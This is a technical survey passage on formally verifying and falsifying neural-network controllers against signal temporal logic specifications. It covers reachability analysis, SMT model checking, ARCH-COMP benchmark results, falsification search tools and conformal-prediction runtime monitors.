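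Hamilton-Jacobi reachability lays a grid over the states and computes, for each grid point, the worst margin a trajectory from there can have, so it needs no enclosing shapes. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared it with NNV, a tool that propagates sets, on a simulated rover with a neural-network controller. Both computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on one graphics card. However, the rover has only three state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, its grid would have a million points, while a 12-variable drone would need 10²⁴.

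### Checking a formula on reachable sets

A set of states can lie partly inside the region where a predicate is true, so *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) uses three truth values. A predicate is true if the whole set lies inside the region, false if the set lies entirely outside it, and uncertain otherwise. The operators combine these values. For example, "false and uncertain" is false, while "false or uncertain" is uncertain.

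An uncertain result can mean that some trajectories satisfy the formula and others don't, that the enclosure is too loose, or that it doesn't yet cover enough time. Besset and colleagues mark each uncertain stretch with the time step that caused it. Their program recomputes only those steps more precisely, or extends the enclosure if it is too short. In one example with nested operators, this was seven times faster than refining without markers.

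This method works well for "always", because every trajectory stays in a region if and only if the reachable set is inside that region at every moment. "Eventually" is harder, because each trajectory may reach the goal at a different time.

Suppose a car starts somewhere in the first 3 m of a road and drives at 2 m/s, and the formula is F[0,5](8 ≤ p ≤ 10), where p is its position in metres. A car that starts at 0 m is in the goal zone from 4 to 5 seconds, and one that starts at 3 m is there from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. Every possible starting point satisfies the formula, but the reachable set is always 3 m long and the zone is only 2 m long, so the set never fits inside the zone. The check therefore returns "uncertain" even when the reachable set is computed exactly, because it requires all trajectories to be in the zone at the same time, which the formula does not.

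Splitting the starting positions solves this case, because cars that start in the first 1.5 m are all in the zone at 4 seconds and the others are all there at 3.5 seconds. Splitting them doesn't help if the uncertainty comes from a changing disturbance. If the speed can vary between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s, a car that starts at exactly 0 m always enters the zone within 5.4 seconds, but its possible positions never all lie in the zone at once. An "or" in the formula causes the same problem when some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

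When a formula doesn't hold for every trajectory, a proof can still give a lower bound on the probability that it holds. Besset and colleagues considered a car driven by a neural network, with normally distributed errors in its steering and throttle response. They found a region of errors for which the formula provably holds. The errors fall in this region with probability at least 0.853, so the car satisfies the formula with at least that probability. Random simulation gave an estimate of about 0.98.

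### Making the formula part of the network

Hashemi and colleagues (2023) encoded the formula's robustness as part of the network, so that a neural network verifier can bound it directly. This works because the minimum and maximum are easy to build from the function max(0, x), which many networks already use:

min(a, b) = b − max(0, b − a)

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a)

A program can chain together a copy of the controller and the system's equations for each time step, then add layers that compute the formula's robustness, ρ, from the resulting states. The input is the starting state, and the output is the robustness of the trajectory that follows. If the lower bound on the output over a set of starting states is positive, every trajectory from that set satisfies the formula.

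This treats "eventually" correctly, because the combined network takes the maximum over time separately for each starting state. In the road example with constant speed and a sample every half second, every car has a sample within 0.5 m of the middle of the zone, so the lowest robustness over all starting positions is 0.5. The verifier still has to find a good lower bound on a maximum of many terms, which may require splitting the starting set.

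The combined network also gets deeper with every time step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) describes the choice between bounding all steps together and bounding them one at a time. Shen and Chou compared the two over ten steps of a neural-network model of a system's motion, with three layers of 96 neurons and random, untrained weights. Bounding the steps together gave slightly tighter sets, but their step-by-step program was about 100 times faster.

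### Letting a solver search for a violation

STLmc, described in POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, turns verification into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver determines whether any values make a logical formula with arithmetic true. Here the formula states that a trajectory follows the system's equations and violates φ. Any values the solver finds describe a counterexample, and if it proves that none exist, φ holds within the chosen limits. The different arrival times under "eventually" add no special difficulty because the solver searches for a single violating trajectory.

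STLmc can also check whether the robustness of every trajectory exceeds a threshold ε chosen by the user, so that a small deviation from the model doesn't invalidate the result. It only checks trajectories up to a maximum time and a maximum number N of discrete changes. In its experiments, POSTECH set N to 20 for systems with linear motion, 10 for polynomial motion and 5 for general differential equations, with a timeout of 60 minutes. For a car model with trigonometric equations, STLmc verified an "always" requirement in under a minute, while the reachability tool Flow* timed out.

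The case studies include batteries, water tanks, thermostats and a railway gate, but none uses a neural-network controller. Adding one would greatly enlarge the search, because each neuron of the form max(0, x) has two cases. A controller with three layers of 64 such neurons has up to 2¹⁹² combinations of cases at every time step. Solvers can rule out many of these together, but exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

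### Faster reachability

DiffReach runs on graphics cards and handles many state variables at once. Shen and Chou tested it on a simulated swarm of six drones, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The calculation took 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, its enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the horizontal enclosure of the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled spread. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this to 1.53.

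Verification is harder over longer horizons. For a drone with a neural-network controller, the enclosure's volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of trajectories for which the longer calculation gave an infinite volume. With eight splits, that share fell to 24% and the ratio for the longer horizon fell to 6.2.

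*Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to speed up the reachability calculation itself. Its program, DeepSTLReach, works backwards from the formula to find the starting states from which some sequence of control inputs can satisfy it. One test required a vehicle with four state variables to wait 5 seconds at either of two waypoints, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 10 seconds. The trained network took 0.038 seconds, compared with 39.5 seconds for a conventional grid calculation. The 0.038 seconds excludes training, which requires the slow calculation to generate examples.

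The result shows that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, but it doesn't prove that a learned controller will choose it. Choi and colleagues also assume no disturbances, and their network only approximates the true set. They penalised errors that make an impossible mission look feasible, but the penalty doesn't rule them out. In 100 random tests, the planner found a valid trajectory from every starting state that the network had classified as feasible and from none of the others.

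DeepSTLReach also has to handle formulas that combine several goals. A vehicle may have time to reach either A or B from its starting position, but not both. Intersecting the starting states that can satisfy F[0,T] A with those that can satisfy F[0,T] B would wrongly include that position. DeepSTLReach instead calculates every order of visits, which means 6 orders for three goals and about 3.6 million for ten.

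### Training controllers that are easier to verify

A verification tool can sometimes bound the reachable states of one controller much more tightly than those of another that behaves almost identically. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore compute reachable sets during training and penalise large ones. In a simulated vehicle, a strong penalty gave much tighter bounds than a weak one, although the sampled trajectories were nearly the same. Shen and Chou found a similar effect in pushing and flying tasks, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

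Training can make a proof over unlimited time possible. In one of Chaudhury and colleagues' experiments, the enclosure at step 23 lay inside the enclosure at step 22. Every state in the step-22 enclosure therefore leads back into it, so the vehicle can never leave. But that enclosure was 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit wide, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, not that it stays inside it.

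### Results on shared benchmarks

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly friendly competition, with a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted speed-ups of up to a factor of ten over the previous year. In the 2026 edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One of them, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of 23 problem instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. The table shows a selection of its results, with times in seconds:

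| System | State variables | Requirement | CORA's result | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | G[0,5](distance ≥ safe distance) | Proved | 3.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | F[0,10](in the goal region) | Proved | 8.0 |
| Drone | 12 | Reach a set altitude within 5 s and stay there | Proved | 33 |
| Airplane | 12 | G[0,2](sideways position and angles within limits) | Violated | 6.8 |
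| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | Avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be at the goal at the end | Proved | 412 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | Same | Proved | 2.3 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | G[8,10](position, angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero) | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | G[0,40](speed limit that depends on distance) | Undecided | 95 |

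The two navigation controllers were the same size and performed the same task, but robust training made the proof about 180 times faster. This supports Chaudhury and colleagues' argument that training should take verification into account.

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable drone but not the docking spacecraft, which has four variables. The docking problem has a longer horizon, a large range of starting positions and a controller with 512 neurons. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but the enclosure grew uncontrollably. The pole result covers only 2.6% of the original starting volume, because CORA needed to shrink the starting range to 40% in each of the four variables.

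CORA first searches for violations by simulation. When a simulated run breaks the requirement, CORA verifies that run with reachability analysis to rule out a numerical error. This can be much faster than proving that the requirement holds, because one trajectory is enough to show a violation.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about complex STL formulas, because nearly all of their requirements are for the system to stay in a region, avoid one or reach one. None resembles the circuit requirement in which every trigger starts a new deadline, followed by a period of stability.

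### What the proofs assume

A proof applies to the real system only if its model includes that system's behaviour. The competition's controllers update their action at fixed intervals, but one of the four tools, immrax, supports only continuous updates, so its results apply to a slightly different system. When the model is learned, as in some of Shen and Chou's experiments, the guarantee covers only the model's predictions. Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured bound on the prediction error, for example by conformal prediction, which would make the overall guarantee statistical.

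A proof holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed limits. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes with a fixed command of −2. CORA's proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds but only this one manoeuvre, so it doesn't show that the controller keeps a safe distance if the other driver brakes harder. An aircraft benchmark requires the aircraft to stay safe for every acceleration a pilot might choose in response to a warning. CORA checked two fixed rules, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Even when both checks succeed, a pilot who mixes the options could follow a trajectory that neither covers.

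Many proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state, but a car or aircraft has to estimate its position from sensors. Lin and colleagues treat the estimation error as adversarial, allowing any error up to a set limit. They analysed a taxiing aircraft that uses camera images to estimate its heading and its distance from the centreline. They proved that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds under limits that covered 99.68% of the errors in a simulated test set. With limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller was no longer safe in the worst case.

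The proof no longer applies to a run once an image has an error beyond the limits, although such an image doesn't necessarily cause an accident. If the aircraft used ten images per second and 0.32% of them independently had errors this large, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive images show almost the same scene. Large errors would probably occur in fewer runs and last longer in each.

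## How do testers search for a violation?

When testers cannot prove that a system satisfies its formula, they can run a simulator and look for one input that makes the trajectory violate it. In this search, called falsification, they treat the system as a black box and use robustness to choose the next input.

### Minimising robustness

The search is a loop:

1. Choose an input, such as throttle and brake settings for each part of a drive.
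2. Run the simulator and record the trajectory.
3. Compute ρ for the trajectory.
4. If ρ is negative, stop, because the input is a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, pass ρ to an optimiser, which proposes the next input.

Falsification minimises ρ, the quantity that guidance maximises. Many of its optimisers need no derivatives, so a tool can compute ρ with the true minimum and maximum instead of smoothed versions.

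Take the formula G[0,20](v ≤ 120), which requires the speed v to stay at or below 120 km/h for the first 20 seconds. Its robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that time. Suppose the tester can set the throttle between 0 and 100% for the first ten seconds (u₁) and again for the next ten (u₂), and the car reaches its top speed of 0.8u₁ + 0.5u₂ at the end. The optimiser doesn't have this equation, only the values of ρ. A simple optimiser might change one setting at a time and keep any change that lowers ρ:

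| Run | u₁ | u₂ | Top speed (km/h) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 89 | 31 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 104 | 16 |
| 4 | 95 | 80 | 116 | 4 |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 123.5 | −3.5 |

The fifth run violates the formula. Only 1.25% of all throttle settings violate it, so a tester who picked settings at random would need 80 runs on average to find one.

A standard benchmark, AT1, has almost the same formula but uses a simulated automatic transmission. Its input is a throttle and a brake value for each of six five-second periods, twelve numbers in all. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) ran 50 random searches on AT1, with 300 simulations each. None of the 15,000 simulations violated the formula, although violations exist.

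### Where the search gets stuck

Two widely used toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, automate the loop. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The tester specifies the formula, the allowed input range and the number of points at which the input can change. The optimisers usually include some randomness. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts an input with a higher ρ so that the search can leave a region where every small change raises ρ.

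Randomness helps less when ρ is flat, or constant over a large region of inputs. Another transmission requirement, AT54, says that a car that shifts into fourth gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. A gear is either engaged or not, so ρ doesn't indicate whether a car came close to shifting too early. The tool ATheNA combines robustness with a score written by an engineer. For AT54, its developers gave robustness no weight and used a score that rewarded particular throttle and brake patterns. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that ATheNA found no violation in ten trials with freely shaped inputs, while random search found a violation in three. On a similar requirement for first gear, search using the engineers' score succeeded in five trials and random search in one.

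One part of a formula can also hide another. The requirement AT6b reads

G[0,30](ω < 3000) → G[0,8](v < 50)

where ω is the engine speed in revolutions per minute. A violation has to keep the engine below 3,000 for 30 seconds and still reach a speed of 50 within the first eight. The robustness is the larger of two numbers, the highest engine speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the highest early road speed. If the engine reaches 4,000, the first number is 1,000 and the second is at most 50, so changes in road speed have no effect on ρ. The optimiser first learns to slow the engine, which usually slows the car too.

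ForeSee, a tool based on Breach, avoids comparing the two numbers by picking one part of the formula at a time and lowering that part's robustness. It uses a tree search to learn which choices lead towards a violation. It found a violation of AT6b in all ten trials, with an average of 252 simulations. Random search also succeeded every time but needed 472. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications (Extended Version)* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) reports that formulas with more operators are generally harder to falsify, and that falsification tools often struggle with complex formulas even when the system is simple.

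Simulation time is the third difficulty. Some industrial models take hours per run, and at two hours each, 1,500 simulations would take 125 days. ARIsTEO, which builds on S-TaLiRo, fits a fast approximate model to a few runs and searches that model for a violation. It then tests the input it found on the original simulator. If the violation doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the approximation and searches again. Ψ-TaLiRo offers Bayesian optimisation, which predicts ρ for untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The optimiser runs the next simulation where a low value seems likely or where little is known.

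### Separating the perception network

A camera makes the input space far larger. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible images, and searching over individual pixels is infeasible. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) splits the problem between the image classifier and the rest of the system. Its example is an emergency braking system that should always keep the vehicle more than 5 m from an obstacle.

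Dreossi and colleagues first use Breach to analyse the system without the real classifier, once assuming a classifier that is always right and once assuming one that is always wrong. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop, and the formula covers five seconds. If the car starts 30 m or less from the obstacle, it violates the formula even if the classifier is always right. If it starts more than 105 m away, it satisfies the formula even if the classifier is always wrong and the car never brakes. The classifier's output affects the result only for starting distances between these two values, a range they call the region of uncertainty.

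A second program then samples images from this region and looks for misclassifications, varying a few parameters of the scene instead of individual pixels. A misclassified image may not lead to a violation, because the car may recognise the obstacle a moment later and still stop in time, so the full simulation has to confirm each candidate. Dreossi and colleagues demonstrated the method on braking systems with several neural-network image classifiers, including AlexNet and Inception-v3. The method needs separate access to the classifier, which a tester of a finished car may not have.

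### Training a generator to produce failures

OGAN, the method of Peltomäki and Porres, replaces the optimiser with a generative model that produces test inputs. The model has no examples of failing inputs to learn from, so it trains against a second network, the discriminator, which predicts the robustness of an input without running the simulator. With a budget of 300 simulations, OGAN works as follows:

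1. Simulate 75 random inputs and compute their robustness.
2. Train a new discriminator on all results so far.
3. Train a new generator to produce inputs for which the discriminator predicts zero robustness.
4. Draw inputs from the generator until one has a sufficiently low prediction, and simulate that one.
5. Add the result to the training data and return to step 2.

Both networks need robustness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a violation. OGAN divides ρ by the largest value possible for the predicate that determined it. A car that reaches a speed of 5 under a limit of 50 has a margin of 45 out of 50, or 0.9. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest possible engine-speed margin in the same formula, would give 0.02 and wrongly suggest that the car was close to a violation. OGAN scales ρ only after the minimums and maximums have selected a predicate, so one part of a formula can still hide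 another.

Peltomäki and Porres ran each search 50 times. The averages count only the runs that found a violation:

| Requirement | Random search | OGAN | Average simulations, OGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | 0% | 82% | 119 |
| AT6b, engine and road speed | 16% | 100% | 132 |
| CC3, distances between cars that follow each other | 100% | 100% | 26 |
| F16, aircraft avoids the ground | 0% | 36% | 183 |
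| NN, magnet held in place by a neural network, looser version | 0% | 24% | 169 |
| CC4, a nested formula about the same cars | 0% | 0% | – |

OGAN clearly improves on random search, but older methods can match it. In 2021 results with the same budget, S-TaLiRo falsified AT1 in every run, using 170 simulations on average. Breach never falsified it with the optimiser used in those tests.

The discriminator's predictions were quite inaccurate, with average errors of 0.2 to 0.3 on many benchmarks, but they were good enough to guide the generator towards low robustness. The extra training is worthwhile mainly for slow simulators. On AT1, OGAN spent 1.2 seconds training for each test and only 0.7 seconds running it.

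Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, train a generator to produce many dangerous scenarios instead of one. In their highway example, another car cuts in from the left. The inputs are that car's relative position, its relative speed and the time at which it starts to cut in. A scenario is critical if it satisfies F(1 − ttc > 0), meaning that the time to collision (ttc) falls below one second at some point. They ran 64 simulations on a grid and 60 more that Bayesian optimisation selected, then fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the inputs with low predicted cost. Sampling from this mixture gives new test scenarios without another search.

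The cost function is zero for every critical scenario, however short its time to collision, which encourages variety. The share of critical scenarios among the samples does not measure how often such scenarios occur on real roads, because the method deliberately concentrates on them.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The ARCH competition also has a category for falsification. Each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. Eight tools took part in 2026, including two new ones. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the input step by step and gets a reward based on how the trajectory so far contributes to a violation. GLLMPro gives OpenAI's language model GPT-5 the formula, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier tests, and the model proposes up to eight new inputs at a time.

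The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded when the input could change only at fixed times. The average number of simulations in successful trials is in brackets:

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) | 5 |
| AT6b | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) | 6 |
| CC5, another nested formula about cars | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (52) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) | 10 |
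| NN, looser version | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | 5 (809) | No result | 10 (170) | 0 |

Ψ-TaLiRo's simulation counts aren't comparable because its search shared a single budget of 1,500 among all requirements for the same system. Its results also date from the previous year.

GLLMPro's first proposal falsified AT1 every time. The prompt included the original signal names, so the language model could guess that full throttle without braking gives the highest speed. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. On CC5, where the right input is less obvious, GLLMPro did worse than random search. CRLFal has the most consistent results in the table, but its team reported none for the neural-network controller.

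Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. Some teams tuned their tools for each requirement, and many tested only part of the benchmark set. The set is also still changing. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes five new benchmarks, each a model trained on trajectories that satisfy a chosen formula. No search reported in 2026 found a violation for one of these, SB2.

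### What a search can establish

A violation found in simulation is a counterexample for the simulator, and anyone can check it by rerunning the same input. The competition does this independently, and some reported violations failed the check. The tool FalCAuN evaluates formulas only at discrete times, and some of its violations disappeared when the check included the behaviour between those times. In another case, the export file rounded throttle values just under the limit of 61.2 up to exactly 61.2, which made valid inputs appear invalid.

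Whether the real system would fail in the same way depends on the simulator and the allowed inputs. Peltomäki and Porres report that different versions of the F-16 model can behave very differently. The transmission benchmark permits full throttle and full braking at the same time, so a search may return a counterexample that no ordinary driver would produce.

A search that finds no violation doesn't rule one out among the inputs it didn't try. On CC4, random search and ARIsTEO found no violation in any of their ten trials, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found one in eight of theirs. When an optimiser guides the search, a failed search also can't be used to estimate the probability of a violation, because the optimiser chooses each input based on earlier results and a thousand tests may all lie in one small region. Tests on inputs drawn independently at random can be used to estimate that probability.

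Part-X, a search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, tries to provide such a statement anyway. It divides the input space into regions, models the robustness in each, and estimates what share of the space violates the formula. For CC4 it found no violation, and both ends of its 95% confidence interval for that share were zero. It gave the same interval for a requirement that a car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, even though it had found violations in all ten trials. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to violate that requirement, which suggests that roughly 1% of inputs violate it.

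## What do a finite number of runs guarantee?

A tester who draws runs independently at random can put an upper limit on how often a system violates its formula, even without seeing a single violation. If the true violation rate is p, one run satisfies the formula with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all satisfy it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1.5%, 200 runs would all succeed with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, which is about 4.9%. After 200 runs without a violation, the tester can therefore rule out rates of 1.5% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05:

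p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs:

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs without a violation, 95% confidence | Runs without a violation, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

If each simulator run takes two hours, the second row requires 25 days of computing and the third about 250. If one of 200 runs violates the formula, the limit rises from 1.5% to 2.35%.

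These numbers don't depend on how many state variables the system has or how large its neural network is, so the approach, known as statistical model checking, is usable where proof tools fail. The 95% describes the test rather than the system. A system with a violation rate of 1.5% passes a 200-run test about one time in twenty, so if its developers repeat the test 15 times, the chance of at least one pass is better than even. The tester also has to draw every run from the conditions in which the system will be used, so runs that an optimiser picks during falsification don't count.

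### Predicting the outcome of a run in progress

A violation rate describes all runs together, but a monitor on board a car has to judge the current drive before it is over. Lindemann and colleagues use a neural network to predict the rest of the trajectory and conformal prediction to work out how wrong the prediction could be. Their direct method has five steps:

1. Record many complete runs. Train the predictor on some of them and keep the others for calibration.
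2. Cut off each calibration run at the same time t, let the predictor fill in the rest, and compute the predicted robustness ρ̂.
3. Compute the true robustness ρ from the full recording. The run's score is ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the k scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the error rate the user accepts. Call this score C.
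5. In a new run, predict the rest at time t, compute ρ̂ and subtract C.

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.6 and the new run has a predicted robustness of 0.8. Its true robustness is then at least 0.2 with 95% probability, so the monitor can predict that the run will satisfy the formula. A predicted robustness of 0.5 would give a lower limit of −0.1, and the monitor could predict neither satisfaction nor violation.

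This works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its still unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability 95% it takes one of the first 95 places, and then it is no larger than C. This holds regardless of the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor produces large scores and a large C, so the limit remains valid but may be too loose to be useful. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the position for a 5% error rate lies beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite limit. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs.

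Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs, and the limit held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two neural-network controllers that keep a car in its lane through a long left turn, using 200 calibration runs for each. One formula limited the car's distance from the lane centre. The other required a car that drifts more than 1.25 from the centre to return within 5 seconds and stay within that distance for another 5. The limits held in 95 of 100 runs for both controllers under the first formula, and in 98 runs for one controller and 92 for the other under the second. If the true rate were 95%, the limit would hold in 92 or fewer of 100 runs about 13% of the time.

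The same predictor served both formulas. A new formula requires new scores but no retraining.

### Bounding each future state first

The direct method gives one number for the whole formula, so it doesn't show which part is at risk. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method that first bounds the prediction error at each future time step, so that the true state lies within a known radius of the predicted one. The monitor computes the worst value of each predicate within that radius and combines these values with the usual minimums and maximums.

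For the parking path at t = 2, three samples are still to come. To keep the total error rate at 5%, the method allows a third of it, 1.67%, for each sample. With 99 calibration runs, the position is 100 × 0.983, rounded up to 99, so the radius at each sample is the largest error in the calibration data. Let these radii be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m:

| t (s) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted obstacle margin (m) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
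| Worst case | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Predicted goal margin (m) | −2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Worst case | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The obstacle part of the formula has a margin of at least 0.4 m, but the goal part's margin could be as low as −0.1 m. The monitor therefore can't guarantee that the car will satisfy φ, but the table shows that the possible failure is missing the goal rather than colliding, which could help a planner decide what to change.

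The indirect method needs more data and gives looser limits. For the F-16's 200 future steps, each step gets an error rate of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the rule selects the largest error at every step. Lindemann and colleagues had too few runs to use the indirect method for the car.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use one quantile to cover all steps instead of dividing the error rate among them. They divide each step's error by the largest error at that step in separate data, and use the largest of these ratios as the run's only score. The radius still grows with time because errors are typically larger at later steps.

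### What the 95% refers to

The rank argument requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) defines scores as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes the condition informally as a distribution that doesn't change between environments or over time. Independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable, but calibration runs on dry roads are not exchangeable with a new run in the rain. Overlapping segments of a single drive also don't count as separate runs.

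Even when the condition holds, the probability is an average over everything that can happen. Suppose 90% of a car's drives are on dry roads, where the limit fails 1% of the time, and 10% are on wet roads, where it fails 41% of the time. Overall it fails on 5% of drives, so the 95% guarantee is met, but on wet roads the limit holds only 59% of the time.

The same averaging affects the monitor's positive predictions. If only 10 of 100 runs get a positive prediction and 4 of those 10 violate the formula, the limit has failed in 4% of all runs, within the allowed 5%, but 40% of the positive predictions were wrong. Lindemann and colleagues report that in 98% to 100% of test runs, a positive prediction implied that the run satisfied the formula. These figures include any runs without a positive prediction, where the implication holds automatically, so they don't give the share of positive predictions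 that were right.

The average is also taken over calibration sets, and one in twenty sets of 99 runs gives a limit that fails on 9% or more of new runs. Cherenson and Panagou therefore choose a higher quantile, which keeps the error rate within its target for all but a small share of calibration sets. To keep the error rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, 99 runs are enough if the user takes the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. At least 59 runs are needed, and with exactly 59 the limit is the largest score. The arithmetic is the same as in the counting test, where 59 runs without a violation rule out a violation rate of 5%.

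Each guarantee applies to one prediction at one chosen time. A monitor that makes ten predictions during a drive, each with a 5% error rate, could be wrong at least once on up to half of all drives. Lowering the error rate to 0.5% per prediction keeps that share to at most 5%, but requires at least 199 calibration runs.

### When the controller reacts to the limit

A passive monitor does not affect the trajectory, but a controller that uses the limit to choose its actions changes the trajectories that the limit describes. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. For example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path, calibrates a radius around it, and plans a route that stays outside that radius along the whole path. If the radius is smaller, the car drives closer, the pedestrian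 reacts more strongly, and the old prediction errors are no longer representative of the new ones.

They simulated such a car with a pedestrian who moves away from it and a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in 90% of runs. When the car recalibrated after each change of plan but didn't allow for the pedestrian's response to the next plan, that share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. In two versions that kept their first calibration, the share ended near zero. The guarantee the planner relied on no longer held in these cases, although a pedestrian who leaves the tube doesn't necessarily get hit, especially when stepping away from the car.

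The correction enlarges the radius before each change of plan. If q is the newly calibrated radius and r the one in use, the next radius r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the pedestrian's path can change for each metre of change in the radius. With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the smallest solution is 1.2 m. The car therefore can't move to 0.8 m at once, but it can approach it over several rounds. In the simulation, the corrected versions kept the pedestrian inside the tube at the target rate, with a final radius of about 0.78 compared with 0.54 for the versions that failed.

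The guarantee depends on a valid κ, and nobody knows the exact value for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data if necessary. The effect can also be small. In a second test, with a quadcopter flying among five others, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected methods caused a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to fly among cautious neighbours, so a change in one neighbour's margin hardly affected them.

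Teams of robots have the same problem, and Cherenson and Panagou conclude that the teams' safety margins generally can't be calibrated offline. Robots on the same mission also influence each other, so five robots don't provide five independent samples. Cherenson and Panagou's method gives each type of robot one score per mission. If at least four of five robots have to stay within their error limits, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for the change of policy.

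### When conditions change

Weather, wear and the gap between a simulator and the real world can change the distribution even if the controller doesn't react to anything. If the user knows how much more or less likely each situation has become, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the change by weighting the more relevant calibration runs more heavily. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to formulas learned from data.

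Zhao and colleagues need only an upper limit ε on the size of the shift. One way they measure the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event with a 3% probability during calibration has a probability of at most 3% + ε in use. The monitor therefore calibrates for an error rate of δ − ε to achieve δ in use. With 99 runs, a 5% error rate and ε = 0.03, it uses the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

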